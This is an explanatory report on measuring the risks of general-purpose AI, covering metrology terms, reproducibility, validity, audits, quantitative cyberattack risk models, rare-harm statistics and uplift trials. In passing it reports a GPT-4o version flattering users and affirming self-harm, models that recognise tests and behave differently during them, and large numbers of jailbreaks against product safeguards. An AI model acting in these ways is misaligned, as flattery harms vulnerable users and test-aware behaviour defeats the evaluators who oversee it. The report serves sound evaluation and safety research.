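# Measuring the impacts of general-purpose AI systems: metrology, reproducibility and third-party audits

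## What does it mean to measure the impact of an AI system?

A general-purpose AI system is an AI model, with its surrounding software, that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to them. Examples include large language models and the agents that companies build on them, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Measuring the impact of such a system means finding out what difference it makes in the world. People in AI safety are most interested in harm, and they want to measure risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Developers use risk estimates to decide whether to release a model, regulators use them to decide what to require of developers, and insurers use them to decide what to cover and at what price.

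Outsiders mostly see these estimates as short claims, for instance that a model does not materially help a novice make a weapon. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Giving such help is OpenAI's threshold for what it calls High capability, and the company switched on the safeguards for that level anyway, as a precaution. It claimed only to lack definitive evidence that the model helps, not to have evidence that it doesn't. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company was treating all three models in its new family as High capability for biological and chemical risk.

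Suppose a developer wanted to support the stronger claim, that its model gives novices no material help. It would first have to define its terms. A novice could be someone with no scientific training or a biology graduate who has never handled a pathogen. Help could mean help beyond a search engine or beyond the models already on the market, and the answers may differ. The developer would also have to decide how large a difference counts as material. It would then have to choose what to measure. People often conflate what the model can do, what it tends to do, what people do with it, and what harm follows.

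### Capability, propensity, use and harm

Capability is what a system can do when testers make it perform at its best. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's flagship model with the filters that block hazardous biology questions turned off, so that it could assess the model itself. SecureBio found the model highly capable on all of its biology benchmarks. This result shows what the model knows and can work out, but not what an ordinary user would get with the filters on.

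Propensity is how often a system tends to behave in a given way. OpenAI tested it differently from capability for an August 2026 update to the same models. It ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort (the amount of computation a model spends on a problem before answering) to get an upper bound. For safety tests, on matters such as disallowed content and mental health, it used the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there. Both choices suit their purpose, but the two sets of results are not interchangeable. A low rate of bad answers under everyday settings is also poor evidence about what a determined user could extract. One large competition found over 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI products, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from more than 100 contributors.

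Use depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can access the model, and whether they act on its output. Researchers study use through usage records. Uplift studies are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. They fall somewhere between studies of capability and studies of use, because real people use the model but researchers set the task.

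Harm is even further removed from what tests measure, and a system can cause it without having any dangerous capability. In April 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. OpenAI's evaluations had reportedly missed the problem, and even a good test of weapons knowledge would not have detected it.

Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without the model and a 3 in 10,000 chance with it. The model adds 10 × (0.0003 − 0.0001) = 0.002 expected successes a year, or one every 500 years. If a hundred novices try, it adds one every 50 years, with no change in any capability score. Multiplying the expected number of added successes by the number of people each would hurt gives one simple measure of risk. A capability test provides only indirect evidence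 about the chance of success, and none about the number of attempts or the number of people hurt. Developers nonetheless often define their risk thresholds in terms of capability tests, using a score as a key risk indicator, which is a measurable quantity that signals unacceptable risk when it crosses a set value.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for the ways a measurement can be good or bad. The standard source is the third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, from JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. Most of the terms apply to AI with little difficulty. Two examples can illustrate them, a kitchen scale weighing flour and a test of 200 written questions on laboratory biology given to a language model.

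| Term | Meaning | Kitchen scale | AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The exact quantity someone intends to measure | The mass of the flour without its bag | The share of questions of this kind that one version of the model, with stated tools and settings, gets right |
| Accuracy | Closeness of a measured value to a true value | 500 g of flour reads as 500 g | The score is close to the share the model would get right over all such questions |
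| Precision | Closeness of repeated values to one another | Five weighings fall within 1 g | Five runs fall within one percentage point |
| Repeatability | Precision when the team, procedure, equipment and place stay the same over a short time | One cook, one scale, one morning | One laboratory reruns the test on the same day |
| Reproducibility | Precision when teams, places or equipment differ | A neighbour's scale agrees | Another laboratory with its own software agrees |
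| Measurement uncertainty | A stated range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand | 500 g, give or take 2 g | 62%, give or take 7 points |

Precision does not guarantee accuracy. A scale with a badly set zero can show the same wrong weight every time, and a test with mistakes in its answer key can produce the same wrong score on every run.

The measurand deserves more care than it usually gets. An earlier edition of the vocabulary defined it as the quantity "subject to measurement", and the current one defines it as the quantity "intended to be measured". JCGM illustrates the difference with a steel rod. If the intended quantity is the rod's length at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, the reading needs a correction because the rod has expanded. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the third edition, concludes that analysts have to think clearly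 about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of whatever they publish. In AI tests, the quantity measured often differs from the quantity of interest. SecureBio's result, for example, came from a "representative launch candidate" with the filters off, while the public wants to know about the released product. JCGM also warns that measuring can alter the thing measured, as when a voltmeter draws down the battery it is connected to. Similarly, some AI models recognise a test and behave differently during it.

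JCGM also defines ordinal quantities, which people can rank but cannot meaningfully subtract or divide, such as earthquake strength on the Richter scale or pain on a scale from zero to five. A percentage of correct answers is an ordinary number when it is used as a count of answers. As an indicator of how dangerous a model is, it is at best ordinal, so a score of 80% does not mean that a model is twice as dangerous as one that scores 40%.

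### What repeated measurements look like

*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (natural language processing and machine learning; Belz, 2021) compares scales with AI tests using real data. Seven weighings of a torc, an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, gave values from 87.2 g to 92 g. In 2021 one person weighed it twice on a pocket scale, getting 87.47 g and 87.37 g, and twice on a bench scale, getting 88.1 g both times. Repeatability was therefore good, within about 0.1 g, while changing the scale moved the result by roughly 0.7 g. The largest gap arose because conservators removed dirt and corrosion from the torc in 1991, which made it lighter. The AI equivalent is a vendor updating a model between two tests.

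Belz's AI example was a program that grades essays by people learning German, Italian and Czech. Its developers had reported a weighted F1 score of 0.726. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Four other teams then produced seven more scores, ranging from 0.680 to 0.732. One researcher ran the original code with the same random seed and got 0.680 on a Mac and 0.722 in a packaged software environment. Belz notes that many people in the field would consider a gap of about this size an impressive improvement from a new system. She summarises the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. For the eight scores it is 3.8%, after a correction for the small sample.

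That figure comes from one small program and does not transfer to large language models, but the procedure does. Belz recommends measuring repeatability first, with every known condition held fixed, and only then varying the conditions. The extra spread in the second stage is an estimate of the effect of changing them. Without the baseline, nobody can separate that effect from ordinary noise.

Computer scientists often use "reproducibility" more narrowly, to mean running the same code again. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result counts as "reproduced" if a different team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and as "replicated" if a different team obtains it with materials it developed independently. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other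 way round, which adds to the confusion. Rerunning the original code changes the team but keeps the procedure and the measuring system, so a metrologist would place it closer to repeatability. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), researchers who tried to repeat studies built on commercial language models concluded that their work met neither ACM definition, partly because the models change.

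The confusion matters when the claim is about safety. If an outsider reruns a developer's script and gets the same number, that shows the script works and the developer reported its output honestly. It is weak evidence that another laboratory would reach the same conclusion about the model with its own version of the test.

### Validity

A scale measures mass fairly directly, but "deceptiveness" and "ability to help a novice" are constructs, abstract properties that people can measure only through indicators such as answers to questions. Measuring an indicator more precisely does not make it better evidence of the construct. A test's validity is the degree to which it supports the claim someone makes from it.

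Internal validity fails when a result is an artefact of the test. A cook who rests a thumb on the pan gets too high a weight for the flour, and a model whose training data contained the 200 questions gets too high a score. External validity is about whether a result holds elsewhere. A scale that works on a level worktop may mislead on a boat, and a model that does well on written questions may be little use to a novice whose experiment has just failed. It may also be more use than the score suggests, since the novice can keep asking questions. Construct validity is about whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure. Weighing a loaf does not show how nourishing it is, however accurate the scale. The biology test has the same weakness if it rewards recall of textbook facts while the claim concerns practical laboratory skill.

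### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can run on many models to compare them. The 200 questions would be one. An evaluation is a broader investigation of a particular system to answer a particular question. It may include several benchmarks and open-ended probing by experts, and it involves decisions that a benchmark leaves open. The most important is elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

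In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information assesses a developer's claims, systems and practices. The confidence its conclusions deserve, called the assurance level, depends on that access and on the depth of the work. For the claim about novices and weapons, a benchmark yields a score and an evaluation yields a judgement about how much the model helps. An auditor would also check whether the developer tested the model it released, whether it left out unwelcome results, and whether the published sentence follows from the evidence. SecureBio is external to OpenAI, but testing one group of capabilities is not an audit of the company. Many writers nonetheless use "evaluation" and "audit" almost interchangeably.

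### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published on 8 May 2025, brought measurement and auditing into one research agenda. It resulted from a conference in Singapore that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government safety institutes, and universities in China, the United States and elsewhere. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority summarise its three tasks for risk assessment as developing methods to measure the impact of current and future systems, improving metrology so that measurements are precise and repeatable, and building what third-party auditors need to validate risk assessments independently.

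The tasks depend on one another. An auditor who repeats a developer's test and gets a different score cannot tell misreporting from noise unless someone has already measured how much the score varies. Even a perfectly repeatable test is not worth auditing if what it measures is unrelated to harm.

The Consensus states that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that benchmarks and audits often have weak internal, external and construct validity. It considers the insurance industry's actuarial methods useful for harms that are easily expressed in money, but liable to miss harms that come from several risks interacting or from systemic causes. It also argues that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. OpenAI seems to have applied such a margin to GPT-5 when, unable to show whether the model had crossed its threshold, it acted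 as if it had. The Consensus is a synthesis of expert opinion, though, and does not estimate how large the failings are or by how much the margins would shrink with better metrology.

A second edition followed in July 2026, after another conference in Singapore that May. It added a fourth area of research, on how society can prepare for AI failures and misuse and recover from them, and a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The new edition drops the separate section on metrology, and its introduction to risk assessment now lists only impact measurement and third-party audits. Some of the metrology content remains under other headings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for better documentation and reproducibility of benchmarks, and for evaluation reports that state the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions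 that link observed behaviour to risk. Much of that list is what a metrologist would call the specification of a measurand.

The 2026 report repeats the earlier judgement that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk.

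## How are the likelihood and severity of a harm estimated?

Analysts usually quantify a risk by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts a chain of events that could end in harm, the probability that the chain does end in harm, and the size of that harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from older safety-critical industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose engineers estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by breaking it into smaller failures and giving each a probability. The approach appeals to AI researchers because, as with nuclear catastrophes, there are too few records of events such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids to estimate their probability directly, but security experts know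 a fair amount about the separate steps such an attack would need.

### Building a risk model

An analyst starts by choosing a scenario narrow enough to put numbers on. "AI-assisted cyberattack" is too broad, so Murray and colleagues specify an attacker, a target and a method. In the example used here, moderately skilled criminal groups try to extort money from mid-sized companies by encrypting their data. All the numbers in this example are invented.

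The next step is to break the attack into stages and estimate each stage's probability of success, first without AI and then with it. Each estimate is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 20% | 25% |
| Get malware running undetected | 20% | 40% |
| Reach and encrypt valuable data | 50% | 50% |
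| Whole attack (the three multiplied) | 2% | 5% |

An event tree shows the same thing as a diagram. It starts from one event, here an attempted attack, and splits at each stage into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Without AI, 80% of attempts fail at the first stage, 16% at the second and 2% at the third, and the remaining 2% succeed. The tree is useful because it includes the failed attempts, which can also cause harm. For example, if an intruder fails to get the malware to run, the company still has to pay for the clean-up.

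Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success costs $100 million. Without AI, the expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × $100 million = $20 million a year. With AI, it is 10 × 0.05 × $100 million = $50 million, so AI adds $30 million a year. If AI also drew in new attackers and doubled the number of attempts, the total would be $100 million and the added harm $80 million. An analyst who looked only at the change in success rate would miss $50 million of that added harm.

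The added 3 percentage points are a guess, and the estimate of added harm depends heavily on them. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, the added harm could range from zero to $100 million a year, five times the original harm.

A bow-tie diagram helps analysts think about safeguards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a fault tree and an event tree joined at a central critical event. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In the extortion example, the critical event might be malware running inside the company. The causes, stolen passwords and convincing fake emails, go on the left with the barriers that might stop them, such as a second login check. The consequences, encrypted data and lost business, go on the right with the barriers that limit the damage,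 such as backups. Analysts can draw the diagram before they have any numbers and use it to see which causes have no barrier.

### Asking experts and combining their answers

Some of the probabilities can come from incident records or uplift studies. Analysts ask experts for the rest. The usual procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. The work on AI risk mostly uses a variant called the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Experts use its discussion stage to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to reach a consensus. In the protocol's fullest form, each expert gives four numbers for each quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

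Analysts then have to combine these ranges. Multiplying the best guesses gives the wrong answer, because a best guess is usually the most likely value, which differs from the average when the range is lopsided. Analysts often represent each range with a PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert thinks there will most likely be 10 attacks a year, but possibly as few as 5 or as many as 40, the mean is (5 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or about 14.

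In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. In the extortion example, one draw might be 8 attempts, a 2-percentage-point increase in the success rate and $60 million per success, which gives $9.6 million. Another might be 15 attempts, a 6-point increase and $200 million, which gives $180 million. The results show how likely each level of harm is according to the experts' estimates, but running more draws does not correct errors in those estimates.

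### Putting a size on the harm

Cyberattacks are a convenient case because most of their harm is economic. Other harms have no obvious common unit. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk on a list over five years. An expert can express doubt by putting, for example, 60 points on "minor" and 5 on "catastrophic". Somebody also has to decide which harms are equally severe, and the researchers ask how many deaths are equivalent to the systematic suppression of voters.

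Levels like these are ordinal, so analysts cannot meaningfully multiply them by a probability. A 10% chance of a level-4 harm is not equal to a 20% chance of a level-2 harm, even though both products are 0.4. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out more generally that the mathematical tools of risk analysis need variables whose type of scale is known. Analysts can avoid the problem by fixing a severity and estimating only the probability of reaching it. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so it does not have to state how much damage is equivalent to a death.

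Multiplying likelihood by severity also fails when the severity is infinite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes, in a discussion of safety arguments for AI, that if someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, any non-zero chance of it gives an infinite risk. Every system with such a chance would then have the same score, so the score wouldn't help in choosing between them.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

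Developers have plenty of benchmark scores, and one way to use them is to ask experts what a given score implies about the chance of harm. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried this for one stage of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy working malware against a large American company. The experts started from a baseline of 25% without AI, which professional forecasters had supplied in another study. They then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest of the five and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the AI could reliably solve and gave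 a new probability.

The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the language models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, which left five for the harder tasks. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, including discussion. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

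The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of the other gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware work is much messier than a puzzle, so solving puzzles shows little. Because the estimates for each stage are multiplied together, this one disagreement would nearly double the estimated harm of the whole attack. Running the benchmark more carefully would not settle it, because the groups disagree about what the benchmark shows.

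The discussion changed some estimates. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30%, apparently because a misunderstanding was cleared up. On the fourth task, a member of the more worried group moved from 40% to 55%, towards the others. Agreement within a panel is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never spoken to each other.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack

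In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a larger attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built risk models for nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, and took baseline figures from past incidents, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. They linked the figures for AI-assisted attacks to scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which uses real software flaws.

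Collecting expert estimates is laborious. For one scenario, extortion of small and medium-sized companies, each expert had to estimate ten quantities twice at five levels of AI ability, giving ranges and reasons. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 language model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

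In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose significantly again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. AI mainly raised the number of attacks in some scenarios, and the success rate or the damage in others.

The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and extortion of large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools of the time would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. The researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the lopsided baseline, which lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction in harm is therefore an artefact of the method.

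The choice of expert can greatly change the estimated harm. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large. The humans also disagreed most among themselves about the quantities with no upper limit, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but others did not, so a narrow range did not reliably indicate that an expert was near the consensus.

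The risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not adapt, both of which push the estimates up. They also omit entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes the estimates down. The "current" setting predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes as bringing a significant increase in hacking ability. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they offer for comparing risks and for other experts to criticise. That advice seems right, given the tenfold gap between the estimates from two sets of estimators.

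### Indicators and thresholds

A developer cannot convene nine experts each time it trains a model, so it needs something quicker to check. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting thresholds in advance. The developer first commits to a risk tolerance, a level of risk it will not exceed, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then uses a risk model to translate this tolerance into thresholds for key risk indicators, such as a benchmark score, and for key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get round them. If a model crosses a risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the control threshold, and if they cannot, development stops until they can.

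Any two of these three settings determine the third. In the invented extortion example, AI adds $30 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the tolerance is $10 million. The developer could proceed if safeguards kept four out of five attackers from getting the AI's help, which would reduce the added harm to $6 million, but not if they stopped only half, which would leave it at $15 million. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a score of 60% on Cybench triggers a specified level of security around the model, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They add that such links remain difficult to establish with current methods.

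Commercial aviation already has a tolerance of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, because society bears the risk. As of February 2025, when they wrote, no AI developer had stated a tolerance.

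The link between the score and the risk is the weak point. The experts in SaferAI's first study were split over whether solving the same puzzles meant a 33% or a 60% chance of working malware. A threshold based on the higher estimate would trigger much earlier than one based on the lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends building a safety margin into thresholds because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, but the size of the margin is also a matter of judgement.

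### Why clean tests say little about rare harms

A developer could try to avoid this guesswork by running the system many times and calculating the rate of harmful results, but rare harms need an enormous number of tests.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

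(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot establish that. A developer would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a million. To demonstrate aviation's standard by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure.

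A claim that a harm is "unlikely" means little without the number of uses and the period it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same harm can look improbable or probable depending on whether the event is defined as "this interaction causes harm" or "some interaction causes harm this year". If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a system used a million times a year has a 63% chance of causing at least one harm in that year.

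Testing the parts of a system separately reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose a harmful answer has to get past two safeguards, and each fails once in a thousand times. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million times, and a developer can check each with a few thousand trials. But a trick that gets the model to give a harmful answer may also get that answer past the filter that checks it, in which case the second safeguard adds very little.

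The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, and a thousand rewordings of one question are not. It also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but people who want to cause harm do not choose their questions at random.

### Why the worst result found is only a lower bound

The failure rate under ordinary use can be almost irrelevant to the risk from a deliberate attacker. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. The risk from ordinary users is small, but once somebody finds that prompt and publishes it, everyone who wants to misuse the model can use it every time. The risk then depends on the worst behaviour that anyone can bring out, which testers cannot measure by sampling at random.

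When testers get a model to do something dangerous, they prove that it can do at least that much. Failed attempts don't set an upper limit on the danger, because they show only that the testers' own methods did not work. Other people will have more time and may have better tools. Campos and colleagues note that prompting techniques and added software can significantly raise a model's abilities after its developer has finished training it.

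A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and testers can raise that bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists several ways: testing a version of the model without its trained refusals, giving it tools, and making small changes to its internal workings to see whether hidden abilities appear. Each one brings the test closer to what a determined attacker could do.

A risk model's total covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of and had time to model. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on total risk. Analysts can still use such estimates to compare how much good two safeguards do, but the estimates are poorly suited to showing that a system is safe enough to release, which requires an upper bound.

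### The objection of false precision

The calculations above turn guesses into dollar amounts, and many people find this misleading. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether detailed risk models were worthwhile with so little data. More detail can give what they call a "false sense of accuracy", because the output depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

One of those assumptions is that stages are independent. Suppose an attack has two stages and half of all attackers pass each one. If passing the first doesn't change the chance of passing the second, 25% pass both. If the same skilled half passes each time, 50% do. AI makes such overlap likely, since a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume independence, partly because modelling dependence is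 demanding. Ten quantities, for example, have 45 pairs, and each pair may be related. SaferAI's cyberattack models account for some of this dependence by using the chance of each step given success in the one before.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that the alternative is to rely on estimates nobody has written down. A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, and Campos and colleagues argue that its choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance that outsiders mostly cannot see. Murray and colleagues add, in their paper on methodology, that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays flat, the risk model has clearly failed.

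This reply is a convincing case for publishing estimates, but it does not show that they are accurate. Because the experts had to give numbers, it became clear that the two groups disagreed over what hacking puzzles show. Knowing this is more useful than a joint statement that AI "may assist" criminals would have been. However, people will repeat a figure of $30 million more often than the range of $0 to $100 million that belongs with it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests giving the range instead of the single number, for instance "between 25% and 50%" rather than "40%", and stating separately how strong the knowledge behind it is. A decision-maker can then judge whether to act or to pay for better evidence first.

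### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurers usually estimate likelihood and severity from past claims, without a panel of experts. If 10,000 similar policies produced 50 claims last year averaging $20,000, the expected loss is $100 per policy. Insurers can then check that estimate against next year's claims. Jackson and colleagues compare estimating AI risk with flood insurance, where analysts can check their predictions against records of actual floods. No such records exist for catastrophic harm from AI, and the estimates are meant to help prevent the events that would test them.

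A short record can also mislead when most of the harm comes from rare events. Suppose 99 in 100 successful attacks cost $10 million and the other one costs $9 billion, for an average of about $100 million. An insurer with records of 50 attacks has a 60% chance of never having seen a $9 billion one, and would then estimate the average at $10 million, a tenth of the true figure. Murray and colleagues list this as a weakness of their cyberattack models too, since experts find extreme events hard to judge by intuition. They suggest modelling such events separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed some amount.

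Some harms have more historical data than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, for which experts can consult decades of breach reports and lists of known flaws, with biological attacks, for which they must reason about events that have not happened. The absence of attacks is some evidence. By the 3/n rule, thirty years without a given kind of attack would put an upper bound of about 10% on its yearly rate. But that bound applies to a world in which attackers did not have today's AI, and people want to know whether AI changes the rate.

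Even the records of cyberattacks are incomplete and inconsistent. Victims often don't disclose attacks, attackers publicise only their successes, and sources give widely different figures for the same losses. The databases also rarely record whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers use it, Jackson and colleagues expect recent attacks that did not involve AI to become harder to find, and without those there is no baseline for measuring what AI added.

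## What do human trials and records of real use show about harm?

When there are too few past attacks to show what AI adds, researchers can run an uplift study, in which two groups do the same task but only one gets an AI system. The best designs are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies, all but one of them randomised trials. The smallest had under 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Despite the name "uplift", AI does not improve people's performance in every trial.

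These trials are becoming more important as benchmarks get too easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that models score near the maximum on many benchmarks, while uplift studies can use harder tasks that are closer to the real risk.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they recruit people with similar skills, often students or professionals. These stand-ins have different motives and may give up sooner. One team wanted to study lawyers but used law students because of the cost. Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete beginners to gain little from a model at first, and possibly more after six months of practice.

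What a trial measures depends on what the control group may use. If the group has only a search engine, the trial measures what AI adds to the internet, but if it has last year's models, the trial measures only what the new model adds to them. An internet-only rule is hard to enforce. Another interviewee pointed out that the control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot.

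Researchers replace the dangerous activity with safer tasks that require similar skills. They can test only a few of the routes an attacker might take, so a trial that finds no uplift on one route does not rule it out on another. They set the criteria for success in advance, and ideally the people who score the work don't know which group produced it. But participants know whether they have an AI, and their expectations may change how they work. Scoring only whether participants complete the whole task matches the threat most closely, but scoring partial progress gives researchers more information when few people finish.

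If a trial finds no difference, either AI makes no difference or the trial was too small to detect one. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. By the standard formula, a trial would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have 80% power. Researchers therefore need tasks that a fair share of unaided novices can complete, and these are easier than the real task.

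### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of novices in a physical biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience attempted five tasks. Together the tasks represented making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and had to find out for themselves which methods and materials they needed.

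Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. The AI group could also use the internet, and its members had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters turned off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, which could watch YouTube and read forums but not post questions. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group each came from.

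The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter to AI making it more than two and a half times as high.

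The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the success rate in the internet group, the researchers calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a true tripling.

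The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% against 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025), but excluding people after random assignment weakens the comparison.

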